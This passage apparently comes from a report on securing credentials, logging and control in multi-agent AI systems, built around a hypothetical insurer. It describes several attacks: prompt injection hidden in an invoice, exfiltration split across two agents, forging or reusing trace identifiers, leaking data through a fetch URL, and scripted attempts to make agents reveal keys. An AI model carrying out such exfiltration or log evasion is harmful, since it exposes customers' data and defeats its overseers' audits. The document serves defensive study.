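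One leak also led to others. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers, who searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, mainly wanted more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The break-in at Drift exposed these tokens even though the customers had no dealings with Drift.

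Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and none of these accounts attributes the theft to Drift's language model. The attackers stole stored tokens, as they could have done from a company that used no AI. The case is still relevant to agents because a hosted agent needs the same kind of tokens, and its provider often stores them for many customers. The case also shows that treating leaks as independent can mislead, since a break-in at one supplier exposed hundreds of companies in the same fortnight.

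Cloudflare took responsibility for its choice of supplier and now recommends steps that deployers can take without waiting for a supplier to act. Deployers can give each application less access, replace secrets often, watch for unusually large exports and accept a supplier's token only from known network addresses. The address restriction might have stopped the attackers, who logged in from rented cloud servers, but it works only if the resource service offers the setting and the supplier uses predictable addresses.

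### Three tiers of governance

How much a deployer can do depends partly on whose agents its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under common rules, which they may agree among themselves or accept from a platform. In open environments, agents meet other agents without shared rules or a central authority.

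| Tier | What the deployer can reach | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The permissions, credentials and shutdown of every agent | Suppliers that carry out its decisions |
| Federated | Its own agents | Shared identities, joint logs, agreed terms for transactions, and a way to settle disputes |
| Open | Its own agents, and the choice of whom they deal with | Public systems for checking and cancelling identities, which are mostly immature |

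The insurer's system spans all three tiers. The insurer governs the coordinator and the document agent, so those two belong to the singular tier. The payment firm owns the payment agent, and a contract sets the rules between the firm and the insurer, so that link is federated. The insurer can stop its coordinator from requesting payments, but it can't inspect the payment agent's configuration or change its bank key.

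A system may end up in the open tier without anyone choosing it. The claims mailbox was built for messages from people, but a policyholder might have a personal AI agent write and send the claim. The insurer has no agreement with that agent's developer and can't tell who else might be controlling it. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may misclassify systems like this because they assume a human is at the other end. They advise companies to treat every such counterparty as untrusted and to limit what their own agents can do in response.

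Revocation gets harder at each tier. Within one organisation, the deployer can change a permission and stop the agents that rely on it. Between organisations, the change has to reach the other party before its agent acts, and neither side alone can undo a completed deal. In open environments, Reid and colleagues find no reliable way to announce a revocation to everyone who might check the credential. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

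The tiers help decide who has to act, but they can make a deployer's position look stronger than it is. Reid and colleagues assign every control in the singular tier to the deploying organisation. They explain in a footnote that this means the organisation has authority over the system, not that it necessarily implements each control. If a vendor runs the agent or its model, they treat the organisation and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

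That is a reasonable way to count agents, but a poor guide to who can misuse or lose a credential. PocketOS had a single coding agent and no outside agents, but the token's scope still depended on Railway. Cloudflare chose Drift and could disconnect it, but Salesloft held the token. A deployer in the singular tier has the authority to give orders about its credentials, but it needs its suppliers to carry them out.

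The framework comes from existing research and conversations with selected companies, so it doesn't measure how often failures occur in each tier. Those conversations suggest most companies are still in the singular tier. Reid and colleagues found that few companies have deliberately connected agents across business functions, apart from coding agents that start their own helpers.

### Could the deployer host everything itself?

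A deployer might try to solve the problem by doing without suppliers. The insurer could write its own agents, run them on its own servers and use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to run. No outside builder or runtime provider would then hold the insurer's secrets.

This would help, because cutting the number of holders from five to two lowers the yearly risk of a leak from 9.6% to 4.0% in the earlier calculation. If Cloudflare had built and run its own chatbot, it wouldn't have needed to give Salesloft a token and would have been protected from the Drift theft. The insurer would also decide how quickly a new secret reaches a running agent, and could write the proxy rule that its runtime provider didn't offer.

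But the insurer would have to do the suppliers' work nearly as well as they did. Suppose the two remaining holders are the insurer and the archive, and the archive's chance of a leak stays at 2%. The total risk returns to 9.6% if the insurer's chance rises to about 7.8%. A bank with a large security team might stay well below that, but a small company that has never run a credential store might not. Reid and colleagues note that organisations can buy agents without the technical expertise to build them. A company that hosts everything itself gives up that option.

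Partial self-hosting can leave gaps that the deployer has to fill. OpenAI doesn't supply its vault's environment credentials to sandboxes that customers host themselves. Anthropic tells customers who host their own sandboxes that they can get the same protection by running their own proxy to replace placeholders with real secrets. A deployer that moves the sandbox and puts the keys in ordinary environment variables would be less protected than before. If it keeps using a hosted model, any secret that an agent prints into its context still goes to the model provider.

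Self-hosting also doesn't make the model's choices more predictable. PocketOS's agent found its token on the company's own machine, and storing a secret in-house doesn't protect it from an agent that can access the same machine. The insurer would still need checks outside the model to limit what its agents can do.

The resource services also limit the insurer's control. The insurer could replace the outside archive with its own and define a scope for reading single invoices. Where it issues the credentials, writes the agents and runs the service, it could get close to full control over what a credential permits. It can't do the same for the claims account, because it has to use a bank to pay its customers, and the bank decides which payment orders to accept, what limits it offers on a certificate and how quickly it cancels one.

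## What can each party see?

Before the insurer pays a repairer €1,200, the claim passes through the systems of a mail provider, a runtime provider, a model provider, an archive, a payment firm and a bank. Each company can see its own part. If the money goes to the wrong account, the insurer has to work out from these partial views which agent acted, with which credential and on whose instruction.

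### Who sees what when an agent fetches an invoice

The table covers one step of the claim, in which the coordinator asks the document agent for the repair invoice and the document agent gets it from the archive. In this example, the insurer has moved its archive key into the runtime provider's vault, and the runtime, like Anthropic's, replaces a placeholder with the key. The builder is the document agent's vendor, and the outside operator is the payment firm. "Visible" means the information reaches a company's systems, even if no one there looks at it. "Only if shared" means the vendor sees the information only if the insurer sends the vendor its records or the vendor's software reports back.

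| | Builder | Deployer | Runtime provider | Model provider | Resource service | Outside agent's operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret's value | Hidden | Only if it kept a copy | Visible | Only if it enters the model's context | Visible | Hidden |
| Prompts and outputs | Only if shared | Visible | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Tool calls | Only if shared | Visible | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
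| Delegation chain | Only if shared | Visible | Visible | Only if an identifier links the calls | Only if the token names the agents | Only if a later request includes it |
| Outgoing request | Only if shared | Only if the runtime or archive shares its log | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
| Effect in the archive | Only if shared | Only if the reply or the archive's log reports it | Only if the reply reports it | Only if the reply reports it | Visible | Hidden |

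The runtime provider sees the most, because it stores the prompts, runs the tools, applies the key and sends the request. But it learns what happened inside the archive only from the reply. If the archive deletes a file along with its attachments and returns "OK", the provider's only record of the result is that "OK".

The archive receives the real key and the exact request, and it can see which file the agent opened or changed. It doesn't receive any of the conversation that led to the request, so it can't distinguish a routine lookup from one caused by a hidden instruction.

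The model provider sees the tool's name, the values the model chose and the result returned to the model, which may be the whole invoice. It doesn't see the request to the archive, because other software builds that request. It would see the key only if something, such as a debug line from a sandbox that had the real value, put the key in the model's context.

Secrets in Anthropic's vault are write-only, so the insurer can see its own key only if it kept a copy elsewhere. An employee who isn't sure whether the vault has the old key or the new one has to test the key or replace it.

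Sometimes the archive is the first to see a mistake in the insurer's settings. According to Anthropic, if a request reaches a service with the placeholder still in it, the customer either turned off substitution for that part of the request or didn't approve the service's host.

### How long the runtime keeps the transcript

The insurer's best record of this step is the session transcript. Anthropic keeps transcripts of hosted sessions until the customer deletes them. Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and outputs, and Anthropic offers it for these sessions only if the customer hosts the agents itself. Anthropic also lists the service as ineligible for use under HIPAA, the US law on health data.

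A hosted session needs some stored history, because an agent may wait hours for a reply and then continue. Long retention also helps investigators, who often start work months after the event. But an insurer that never deletes anything will accumulate years of policyholders' letters, addresses and invoices on another company's servers.

The runtime's records can also tie a session to a person. The insurer can label each vault with the ID it uses for a claims handler, and Anthropic presents this as a way to track which user an agent acted for. The label stays with the runtime, however, so the archive receives the key without it.

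### The payment agent is opaque by design

The insurer can see much less of the payment itself. The payment firm runs the agent that makes the payment, so it has the prompts, the tool calls and the request to the bank. The insurer has only the message its coordinator sent and any reply.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, under which agents cooperate through declared capabilities and exchanged information, and don't need to reveal their plans or how their tools work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the client gets a card, a task ID and the states that the task passes through. The client doesn't get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

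The agent's operator writes the card, which is a public description of the agent. The client can also ask for a task's current state, results and recent messages, or subscribe to live updates, but the operator may return fewer messages than the client requests. For a €1,200 payment, the insurer might receive a receipt and learn that the task is complete, but it wouldn't learn whether the agent tried two other accounts first.

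The payment firm has good reasons to keep its agent's workings private. The agent's plans and tools might reveal how the firm detects fraud, and its logs might include other customers' payments. Companies would also connect far fewer agents if each connection meant opening their systems to the other side. The protocol doesn't forbid disclosure, so the insurer can ask for more detailed records in its contract.

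The insurer may need details of the payment agent's permissions for its own paperwork. Hsu and colleagues want a financial firm's deployment record to include what a second agent may do on behalf of the first. The insurer can't complete that part for the payment agent unless the payment firm supplies the information. The payment firm may not have all of it, since Hsu and colleagues note that teams don't always fully measure the reach of their own agents.

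### Why a service may record only an account

A service usually logs the identity that a credential proves. The insurer's API key for the archive proves only that the caller has that key, so the archive logs the insurer's account. The entry would be the same whether the caller was the document agent, an employee's script or someone who had stolen the key.

With OAuth, the mail provider can log both the claims handler's name and the application, because it issued the token to a registered application. An impersonation token names only the handler, so the provider can't identify the application from it. The bank's log entry shows the payment firm's certificate but neither the insurer's coordinator nor the claims handler.

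*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes how gaps in a log break a chain of responsibility. Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses another company's skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log includes Agent B's call, but not the fact that Agent A started the task or that Agent B picked the skill at runtime.

The paper proposes two measures of this problem. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and attribution chain depth is the average number of steps recovered. If the insurer could trace 60 of 100 archive requests back to a claims handler, attribution completeness would be 0.6.

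*SARC* (2026) points out that an agent acting for a user is not the user, and that a trace has to distinguish the two. It also warns that a log can be complete in form and still fail to show who acted for whom. A workflow loses that information when it condenses several agents' work into "the agent decided X".

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a working system they built, in which agents checked the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. The company's access system was designed on the assumption that every account belonged to an employee with a job description, and it had no process for giving an agent narrow permissions. The agents ended up with service accounts (accounts for software) that could do far more than any single task required. Auditors who reviewed the accounts found permissions that nobody could justify.

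Surapani and colleagues call the result an attribution gap, in which a request has a valid credential and passes every check but cannot be traced to a task that a person authorised. They consider such a request more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity company that sells products for this problem. Only 28% of organisations in the survey could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, but the other 72% may well be able to trace some of what their agents do.

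### Four accurate logs and no chain

Even if every company keeps a log and every entry is correct, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what happened. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage application that four agents handle. Each agent keeps a full log in its own database, but nothing in the logs connects one agent's action to the next agent's.

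The insurer's claim could leave a similar set of records:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runtime's transcript | 10:02:11, session 41: document agent requests the invoice for claim 5512 |
| Archive's log | 10:02:12, insurer's API key: file 88213 read |
| Payment firm's log | 10:03:40, insurer's coordinator: task 907 accepted |
| Bank's log | 10:03:52, payment firm's certificate: €1,200 paid |

Anyone could match these log entries by time if only one claim were in progress, but matching them is much harder when 30 document agents use the same key. Suppose the archive's log has another entry at 10:02:13, in which the same key is used to open file 88214, a different customer's invoice. Another agent may have needed that file, a hidden instruction may have led the first agent to it, or someone may have a stolen copy of the key.

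The insurer could search all 30 transcripts for the file number. If it isn't in any of them, theft becomes more likely. But this works only if the transcripts are complete and include file numbers, and a tool that fetches "the invoice for claim 5512" may never show the file number.

Nguyen and colleagues list several reasons why traces are incomplete. One framework logs tool calls, another logs changes of state and a third logs messages, so an action that crosses from one framework to another may not appear in full anywhere. Full traces also slow a system down, but a company that saves only every tenth step will miss most short attacks. And when agents pass on summaries, they may leave out the reason for a decision.

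An attack can look harmless in each agent's log. In one example, an agent may read customer records but can't send email, and a second agent may send email but can't read the records. An attacker gets the first to fetch the data and the second to send it out. Each agent used only the permissions it had, so someone reviewing either log alone would find nothing wrong.

These examples come from a list of about 1,700 candidate threats that Nguyen and colleagues produced with generative AI and a certified specialist then reviewed. The list is useful for finding weak points, but it provides little evidence of how often any of them causes trouble.

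There is better evidence that ordinary logs are a poor way to find the agent at fault. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) built 975 pairs of business tasks for groups of agents. The tasks in each pair were the same except that one of them included a participant that misused the protocol, for example by overstating what it could do. The paper then tested how well an audit could identify that participant, first from the protocol's own logs and then with added evidence linking the agents' actions.

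They scored the audits with F1, which falls from a perfect 100% when an audit blames the wrong agent or misses the right one. Besides A2A, they tested the decentralised Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which sends messages through a central coordinator.

| Protocol | Score with its own logs | Score with linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
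| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

BCS did best with its own logs because one coordinator could see most of the routing. But it scored only 11.1% when the misconduct concerned an agent's identity. Its logs showed that an agent belonged to a session, but not who had chosen that agent or whether it was authorised for its role.

The added evidence covered which agent the system selected, which one received the message, which one first relied on it and what changed as a result. Liu and colleagues could collect this because they ran every agent. The insurer doesn't run the payment agent, so it would need the payment firm's cooperation to get the same result. The tasks were also artificial and mostly ran in a fixed sequence, which should make them easier to reconstruct than the work of a busy claims department.

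### What a shared identifier would repair

The simplest improvement is to attach the same identifier to every record of a claim. If the coordinator sent "claim 5512" with each request and every company logged it, an investigator could collect all the entries with one search. The insurer could also ask the payment firm to put the claim number in the payment reference, so that it appears in the bank's records.

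Guda and colleagues adopted this remedy. Their system already logged its tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could match them to the applicants' cases. They added the case's identifier to each tool call, which took a lot of work because the system was already in use. They also found that the most useful place to record evidence was where one agent passed a message to another, rather than where the software called the model. These findings come from a single deployment that they built themselves, but the failure is plausible because the logs looked adequate until someone tried to use them.

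An identifier helps only as far as companies pass it on. *ExecWeave* (2026), a design for tracing what agents do across layers of software, connects records by exact shared request identifiers where it can. Where a system has dropped the identifier, *ExecWeave* uses weaker evidence that two records belong together and marks the connection as weaker. This approach would also suit the insurer, whose archive may have no field for a claim number.

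A2A scored 20% in Liu and colleagues' test, even though it has task IDs and an optional context ID that groups related tasks. The IDs connected messages that belonged to the same task, but they didn't show which agent had relied on which message or what it did next, so an investigator still has to work out what caused what.

The identifier also does not prove that anyone had permission. A hijacked document agent would still attach "claim 5512" to a request for the wrong file, and a thief with the archive key could copy a real claim number from an old request.

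Attackers can also tamper with the identifiers. Nguyen and colleagues describe three ways: changing the ID partway through so that one task looks like two, reusing a real ID so that malicious actions blend in, and creating thousands of fake traces to hide the real one. Signatures help against forgery, but *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) argues that they aren't enough. When each agent chooses the next, no party sees the whole chain, so an outsider can verify the sequence only if each signed record also links to the one before it.

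Records can also disappear. Surapani and colleagues point out that an investigator needs every intermediate log to exist at the same time. If the runtime kept its transcript for three years and the archive deleted its logs after 30 days, the transcript would still contain the document agent's request, but the insurer couldn't check what the archive had done with it.

### The 2024 proposal and what came of it

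Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that societies would need to know where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and called for more study of these measures and their harms before anyone required them.

A service that received an agent identifier would know that an agent was involved, and possibly which one. The identifier could come with an "agent card" listing the underlying system's test results and past incidents, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies behind the agent. A bank could then refuse requests from agents that didn't meet its security standards.

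Real-time monitoring would flag or block bad behaviour as it happened, without requiring anyone to store the agent's activity, which matters to customers with confidential data. But it could catch only problems that software can recognise at once, such as an agent exceeding its spending limit. Logs would cover the rest. Chan and colleagues expected the logs of the company running the agent to show more about how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's logs to show more about the tool's own effects.

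Companies have since adopted parts of this, though not necessarily because of the paper. Microsoft and Google now offer agents their own accounts, so a service that accepts those accounts can log the agent by name. A2A also has agent cards, but they contain much less than the 2024 version. They list the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements, but don't have to include test results or past incidents. The operator writes the card, so it is not an independent assessment of the agent.

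Logging is the most developed form of visibility. Hosted runtimes routinely store transcripts. Reid and colleagues treat a log of the full chain of agents as a foundational control, and report that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires one. They also want each running copy of an agent to have a lasting ID. If 30 document agents share one ID, the log can't show which of them opened the wrong file.

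Monitoring across companies has made less progress. Chan and colleagues suggested combining information from several agents to detect behaviour, such as price-fixing, that looks innocent in any one of them. Someone would have to see inside all of those agents, but A2A lets each company keep its own agent's workings hidden. They also noted in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A hosted runtime can now record sub-agents that start within its own sessions, but it may have no record of those that an agent starts through another company's service.

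### The cost of seeing more

A trace detailed enough for someone to answer every question about a claim would also contain nearly all the information in the claim. Surapani and colleagues want logs to include the original instruction, the chain of delegation, each tool's inputs and results, and the decision to allow or refuse each action. They concede that a complete log would be a high-value target because it might hold personal data, the agents' reasoning and token details.

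A transcript might also hold working credentials, such as a session token that a service returned and the agent's code then printed. Most such tokens expire quickly, but a long-lived one could still work when someone reads the transcript months later. The attackers in the Drift theft searched stolen customer records for credentials left in them.

Sharing traces more widely adds to the risk. The insurer could send full transcripts to the document agent's vendor to help it fix bugs, and to the payment firm to justify each payment. Two more companies would then hold customers' bank details, and either could leak them.

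Chan and colleagues raise the broader worry that governments or the companies running agents could use information about the agents for surveillance. If agents do more and more of people's errands, this information will reveal more about the people themselves. It would also be easier to collect, since a few companies run most of the agents.

They suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records each party gets. A researcher might need only totals, and an auditor might get records with the names removed. An investigator who showed a compelling need would get identifiable records, perhaps after a third party approved the request. Surapani and colleagues add encryption of sensitive fields and limits on how long companies keep logs.

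A reasonable compromise is for the insurer to keep two records. The first would be a short log of the time, claim number, agent, credential name, action and result, with no secret values and little personal data. The insurer could keep this log for years and share it with the payment firm. The second would be the full transcripts, which only a few investigators could see and the insurer would delete after some months. The log would show that the document agent opened the wrong file. But if an instruction hidden in an invoice caused the error, that text would be only in the transcript, and an investigator who started after the transcript was deleted wouldn't find it.

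## Can control be divided so that no party must be trusted with everything?

A hosted runtime may store the insurer's archive key, attach it to requests and keep the record of how the agents used it. If an intruder breaks into that runtime, the insurer has to investigate using evidence from the breached company. Several newer designs split these jobs between different parties. Some software still has to use the secret, so all of these designs still require trust, but they change who runs that software and who can check its work.

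### A broker that keeps the key

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent and holds its secrets. The agent asks the broker for a capability, which is a limited right to have the broker do one kind of thing with a key. If the insurer's document agent needed an invoice, the process would go like this:

1. The agent's software opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so one process can't pose as another.
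2. The agent requests a capability to use the archive key within certain limits, such as read requests to the archive's address for files in the invoice folder.
3. The broker compares this with the insurer's policy. It grants the capability, refuses it or demands an extra approval.
4. If the broker grants it, the agent gets a handle, a reference to the capability. The agent sends the handle back with the details of one request, a sequence number, a one-time value and the time.
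5. The broker checks that the handle belongs to this session, hasn't expired or reached its maximum number of uses, and isn't part of a repeated message. It then checks the request against the agreed limits, adds the key and contacts the archive.
6. The broker records the event in a log designed to reveal later changes.

The hosted vaults' proxies check where a request is going. CapSeal's broker also checks the request's type, its path and the structure of its data, so the insurer could use it to restrict a key that the archive sells only with full access. The broker also removes credentials from replies, which Anthropic's proxy doesn't do. For SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote computers, the broker checks the remote machine's identity against one fixed in advance, then runs the command itself.

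The broker, not the agent, therefore holds the key. The agent can still use the key through the broker, but whoever runs the broker limits that use and can cancel a handle immediately. The archive still decides what the key permits and when it stops working, and anyone with another copy of the key can bypass the broker.

The design also puts a lot of trust in the broker, which grants each right, enforces it and records its use. Jin and colleagues assume that the broker and the operating system work correctly and that no attacker has administrator access to the machine. They suggest running the broker in specially protected hardware, but their prototype doesn't. The insurer has to trust its own administrators if it runs the broker itself, or trust the runtime provider again if the provider runs it.

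### Tests of the broker

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that give the agent its secret directly. They used scripted prompts to try to make the agent reveal the secret or use it outside its limits.

| Outcome | Both direct-secret systems | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent revealed the API key | 100% | 0% |
| Agent revealed the SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Agent used a credential outside its limits | 0% | 0% |
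| Agent completed a legitimate task | 100% | 100% |

The API-key result is expected from the design, since an agent can't reveal a key it never had. The misuse test can't show that the broker prevents misuse, because none was recorded in the unprotected systems either. The reported confidence intervals correspond to about 100 trials of each scenario.

The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. This nearly doubled the time for the web request, but only because the test server was local and answered in 0.16 milliseconds without the broker. Nobody would notice the added time over the internet. The measurements exclude the model's response time, and waiting for a person's approval would take far longer than either.

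### Corvic's test of its own vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test of a commercial product, Corvic Security Vault. The five authors, who all work for Corvic, ran two experiments on September 27, 2026.

Corvic's vault gives the agent's code the names of its connections to outside services, but not the credentials. When the code contacts a connected service, Corvic's software adds the credential outside the sandbox. The researchers gave each experiment one connection and recorded the expected result of every check beforehand. All 16 checks, across seven areas of security, matched the expected results.

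The GitHub experiment provides the best evidence. The code sent GitHub a request, without a credential, to identify the account in use, and GitHub returned an account, so Corvic's software must have added the credential on the way. The code then sent requests to two echo services, which return whatever they receive, and neither had received the credential. An unrelated service rejected the code's request because it contained no login.

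The researchers also looked for secrets inside the sandbox and found none in its 20 environment variables or in 12 common locations for credential files. They got no response from the cloud metadata addresses, which Unit 42's malicious tool had used to obtain a token on Google's platform.

The other experiment used FRED, an economic data service. Its authenticated request failed because the vault was set to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration mistake that exposed nothing. Because of this failure, only the GitHub experiment shows the vault applying a credential in one place and withholding it elsewhere.

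Sixteen checks are too few to establish how often the vault fails, and the researchers didn't test redirected requests, the renewal of OAuth tokens or a connected service that an attacker controls. They also didn't verify how Corvic encrypts secrets, separates its customers and limits its administrators' access, or whether its audit logs are complete. The experiments suggest that an agent's code can't easily get the secret from the vault, but they don't establish how far a customer can trust Corvic, which now holds the secret.

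### Keeping the secret in the customer's account

A customer may want to keep control of its secrets while another company's software uses them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now allows you to bring your own secrets* (June 1, 2026) announced such an option. Previously, AWS's identity service for agents created and managed the stored secrets itself. Now a customer can create a secret in AWS Secrets Manager, a general-purpose store, and tell the identity service where to find it.

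The customer chooses the encryption key, the schedule for replacing the secret and the policy on who may read it. Swara Gandhi, an AWS solutions architect, adds that the secret can be stored in a different AWS account in the same region, or come from another company's secret manager through a connector. An insurer's security team could therefore keep the archive key in its own account, away from the developers who build the agents.

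This gives the customer more control over how the secret is held, and the customer can quickly cut off the agent service's access to it by changing the policy. That wouldn't revoke the key at the archive or recall a copy that an agent had already obtained.

AWS says the option gives customers ownership of their secrets "without changing how AgentCore Identity uses them at runtime". AgentCore Identity still reads the secret, and an agent that retrieves an API key still gets the real value. The customer no longer has to rely on AWS's agent service to manage the secret, but still has to trust AWS as a company, because AWS runs the store, the encryption service and the agent platform.

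AWS also offers an option that avoids a shared secret, called Private Key JWT. An agent platform logs in to an authorization server by signing a short statement, and the server checks the signature with a public key. Gandhi describes a setup in which the customer creates the signing key in AWS's key management service and registers the public key with its identity provider. The insurer would then have no client secret to copy into the runtime, although the runtime could still request signatures.

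### Running the sandbox on the customer's servers

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a different split, in which the customer runs the agent's tools and Anthropic runs everything else. The insurer would install a program called a worker on its own server. The worker collects tasks from a queue at Anthropic and downloads the agent's skills and stored memories. It then runs the model's tool calls and sends back the results.

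| | Anthropic's sandbox | Customer's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Model and agent loop | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Commands and code | Anthropic | Customer |
| Secrets for command-line programs | Anthropic's vault | Customer, which can run its own proxy |
| Tokens for MCP servers | Anthropic's vault | Anthropic's vault, unless the customer's worker offers those tools itself |
| Enforcing the sandbox's network limits | Anthropic | Customer |
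| Tool inputs and results | Anthropic | Customer and Anthropic |

The insurer could keep its archive key on its own servers and write a proxy that attaches it only to requests for invoices. It could also have the worker offer "read email" as a custom tool, so that Anthropic wouldn't need the mail token. The insurer, instead of Anthropic, would then hold both secrets and could limit their use. But the model at Anthropic would still trigger their use, and Anthropic would still receive the emails and invoices that the tools return.

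The insurer would also take on a lot of security work. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting the sandbox's network access, separating the tools inside it and deleting leftover data. Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox and couldn't detect malicious software that came with it.

The worker needs a new credential, the environment key, which lets it collect tasks from one queue and submit results. Anthropic advises customers that run untrusted code to use separate environments, because a stolen key would otherwise give access to other users' sessions. Anthropic can't tell whether someone has copied the key, but it checks the key on every request, so revocation takes effect on the worker's next call.

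Anthropic runs the agent's web search and web fetch tools on its own servers, so their traffic bypasses the customer's firewall, and a self-hosted sandbox doesn't limit them. A hijacked agent could put details from an invoice into a web address and ask the fetch tool to open it. The insurer has to restrict the domains for these tools separately.

"Self-hosted" can also mean that the customer rents the sandbox from a third company. According to Anthropic, Vercel's firewall adds credentials as requests leave the sandbox. Cloudflare describes a proxy that can do the same. Either arrangement would keep the archive key away from Anthropic, but the insurer would have given it to Vercel or Cloudflare instead. Anthropic has a separate option for customers that want to run the whole agent service themselves.

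### Records that a customer can check

So far, the party that uses a secret also writes the record of its use. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) want customers to be able to check that record without relying on the operator. Both work for Aurite AI, which is developing the system they describe.

Their software decides whether an agent may take an action and records each decision in a chain of signed entries. In its simplest form, a chain like this uses a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry *i* depends on the entry itself, *rᵢ*, and on the previous fingerprint:

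hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Suppose entry 2 allows the insurer's coordinator to request a payment of €1,200, and someone later changes the amount to €12,000. The fingerprints of entry 2 and every later entry no longer match. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate and re-sign them all. Oswal and Cadeddu keep the signing key in a key management service that never exports it. The customer can download the entries and check them with a separate program on its own computer.

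This moves part of the power to observe from the operator to the customer, but Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign the new version. The customer would catch this only if it had an earlier copy for comparison. It wouldn't have to save the whole record each day, because the latest fingerprint is enough to reveal changes to anything before it.

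The software makes every action wait for a network request, a policy check and a database write. If it also signs each entry before answering, requests must wait for one another. Signing shortly after answering is faster but leaves a brief period when someone could change an entry undetected. Each agent also needs a helper program to obtain its identity. If the system that makes the decisions fails, all the agents have to stop.

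Oswal and Cadeddu had only a few private pilots and report no measured results. They do describe a failure in which one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A customer could guard against this by occasionally giving the verifier a deliberately altered record.

### An unaltered record may be incomplete

A valid signature doesn't prove that the record is complete. If the insurer receives only the first 80 entries of a chain of 100, all 80 can pass every check. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore want each export to state which period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't determine this, it should report that the record is incomplete. Their own software originally handled this incorrectly.

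Even the full chain contains only activity that passed through the software. A thief who copied the archive key and contacted the archive directly would leave no entry. The entries also record decisions rather than results, so the insurer could prove that the coordinator had permission to request €1,200 but not that the bank paid it.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate for each important action, in a format that works across runtimes. The certificate combines the proposed action, the permissions, any human approval and the outcome with a fingerprint of the record. It can also include receipts from software that checked the action at up to four stages, such as before and after a tool call. The "proof" is evidence for an auditor, not a mathematical proof that the action was right.

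Wang measures how many of the expected receipts arrived:

completeness = expected receipts that arrived ÷ expected receipts

If an action should produce four receipts and only two arrive, its completeness score is 0.5. Wang tested the system on 96 traces, made by running 24 scenarios on four types of runtime. The fingerprints were stable for every trace, but the average completeness score was 0.516. So the system could confirm that nobody had changed its records even though, on average, nearly half the expected receipts were missing.

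The low score was partly deliberate, because Wang included runtimes that supply evidence only after an action. It isn't an estimate of what companies would find in practice. Wang, who works for Ond Holdings, hasn't published the scenarios, so nobody else can repeat the test.

The insurer could look for missing entries by comparing its broker's record with the archive's log. If the broker sent 410 requests with the key and the archive received 412, either the broker lost two entries or someone else used the key. This comparison needs the archive's cooperation, and it works best if only the broker is supposed to have the key.

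### Can an agent cause harm without seeing the key?

The main objection to dividing control this way is that an attacker who controls an agent may not need its secrets. As with a hosted vault, a hijacked document agent could get a broker to delete files unless the broker's policy forbids it.

Kenney and colleagues largely agree. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In their judgment, Corvic's vault reduces the threat from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, and the threat from hidden instructions from 25 to 12. The threat from a connection with too much access falls only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete files can still delete them when it is kept in a vault. Kenney and colleagues are rating their own product, though they acknowledge its limits.

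Hiding the key is still worthwhile. A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere until someone revokes it, while a hijacked agent can act only while it is running and only through the software that handles its requests. The insurer can set limits in that software.

Limits on an agent don't protect a secret it can read, either. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) write in *L3M* that "bounded authority is not secrecy". L3M, a system developed at Amazon for running agents, gives each agent specific permissions and uses ordinary software to enforce them. An agent that can read a key could copy it into a file it has permission to publish. So the insurer needs to both hide the key and restrict what the agent can do with it.

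Eisenach and colleagues assume that a hidden instruction has succeeded and the model will do whatever the attacker wants. The attacker can then take only the actions the agent's permissions allow, which is the argument for keeping those permissions narrow. However, an agent allowed to pay repairers can still pay the wrong one.

### Approving one exact action

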